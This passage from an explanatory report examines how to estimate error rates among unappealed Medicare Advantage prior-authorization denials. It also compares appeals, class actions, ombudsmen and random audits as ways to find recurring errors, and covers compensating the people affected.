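| Appealed and upheld | 24 |
| Never appealed | 880 |

The 80% may not hold for the 880, so it doesn't show that another 704 patients wrongly went without approval. As with the 90% figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, patients probably appealed their strongest cases, and some may have won with new evidence. Insurers also have a reason to reverse denials on appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that if a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating.

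Figures for care after a hospital stay fit the idea that people appeal their best cases first.

| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Reversed per 1,000 denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 171 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 133 |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 130 |

Appeals succeeded less often for the types of care where patients appealed more often. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison covers three types of care that also differ in other ways.

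A random sample gives a better estimate because it includes denials that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019. Coding experts and physicians reviewed the eligible ones, and the report estimated that 13% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules.

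If that share still holds, 130 of the 1,000 denials were wrong by this standard. The number of wrong denials among the 880 that patients didn't appeal could be anywhere from ten, if all 120 appealed denials were wrong, to 130, if none were. The error rate for unappealed denials would then be between about 1% and 15%, far below 80%. Even so, with 4.1 million denials a year, there would be about 41,000 to 533,000 requests that met the rules but whose denials nobody appealed.

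The range is rough because the sample is old and has its own margin of error, and because insurers could at the time apply some extra criteria of their own, which a 2023 federal rule has since limited. Newer data do not make it more precise. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of standard requests in 2025, but insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

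A very high reversal rate can still be a warning. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth, which handles Walter's care, refused 14% of requests for admission to a nursing facility in June 2024. Insurers that reviewed requests themselves refused 11%. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, they won 97% of the time. These reversals cannot be evidence against nH Predict if, as UnitedHealth says, coordinators had stopped using it for prior authorization a year earlier. But something was wrong with the first reviews or the information they used, and people can start looking for the problem without knowing the error rate of the unappealed cases.

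### Finding errors that recur

When a patient wins an appeal, the insurer can approve her treatment but keep applying the faulty rule to other patients. Australia's benefits agency similarly kept using its Robodebt method after tribunals rejected individual debts.

| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | Brings in facts the system lacked | Usually corrects one case |
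| Class action | Can win money for thousands of people | Slow, expensive and limited to shared legal claims |
| Ombudsman | Free, and can investigate a pattern of complaints | Often can only recommend changes |
| Audit of random cases | Finds errors that nobody complained about | May miss rare errors |

The same federal audit shows how one ordinary file can reveal a repeated error. An insurer had refused to pay $108 for physiotherapy because its software chose the wrong tax number for the clinic, which made the clinic appear to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer noticed the error only when auditors asked for the file, and then reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. A clinic would have little reason to hire a lawyer over $108, and a judge hearing its appeal might never have learned of the other requests.

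Audits are best at finding common faults. A random sample of 250 denials has about a 71% chance of including a fault that affects one denial in 200, but only a 12% chance of including one that affects one in 2,000. A rare fault that leaves someone without urgent care is more likely to be discovered through a complaint. Agencies should therefore record why each appeal succeeded and search other files for the same circumstances.

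Ombudsmen and regulators can connect complaints that seem unrelated if they read them and the organisations they question answer honestly. Australian officials misled their Ombudsman about Robodebt. In Britain, campaigners have threatened the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints (*UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, Computer Weekly, 2026).

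Class actions have more force because a court can order an organisation to produce documents and a settlement can bind it to pay. But they need a question that has the same answer for everyone, such as whether the law allowed income averaging. Whether someone needed another week of nursing care depends on the patient, which is one reason the patients suing UnitedHealth do better to argue about who made the decisions.

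### Repayment and compensation

Reversing a decision does not undo its effects. According to KFF's article on post-acute care, denials delayed care after a hospital stay by an average of five to six days, and many patients owe a daily charge while they wait in hospital. If Walter wins his appeal, his insurer has to cover the nursing facility, but it does not have to compensate him for a fall at home or pay his daughter for the work she missed.

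The GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but only if the organisation broke data protection rules and the person can prove the harm. A refusal can be wrong without breaking those rules. American claimants may first have to establish that they can seek damages from a state, as claimants in Michigan did.

Requiring each person to apply for a refund also repeats the problem with appeals, because the people least able to contest a decision are often the least able to claim. An agency that finds a repeated error usually has the records to identify most of the people it affected, and can pay them without waiting for them to apply. The US transplant network came close to this when it made hospitals search their waiting lists for Black kidney patients who were owed credit for waiting time. Losses that differ from person to person, such as illness or eviction, still need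 individual claims, but the agency can at least write to everyone affected and explain how to make one.
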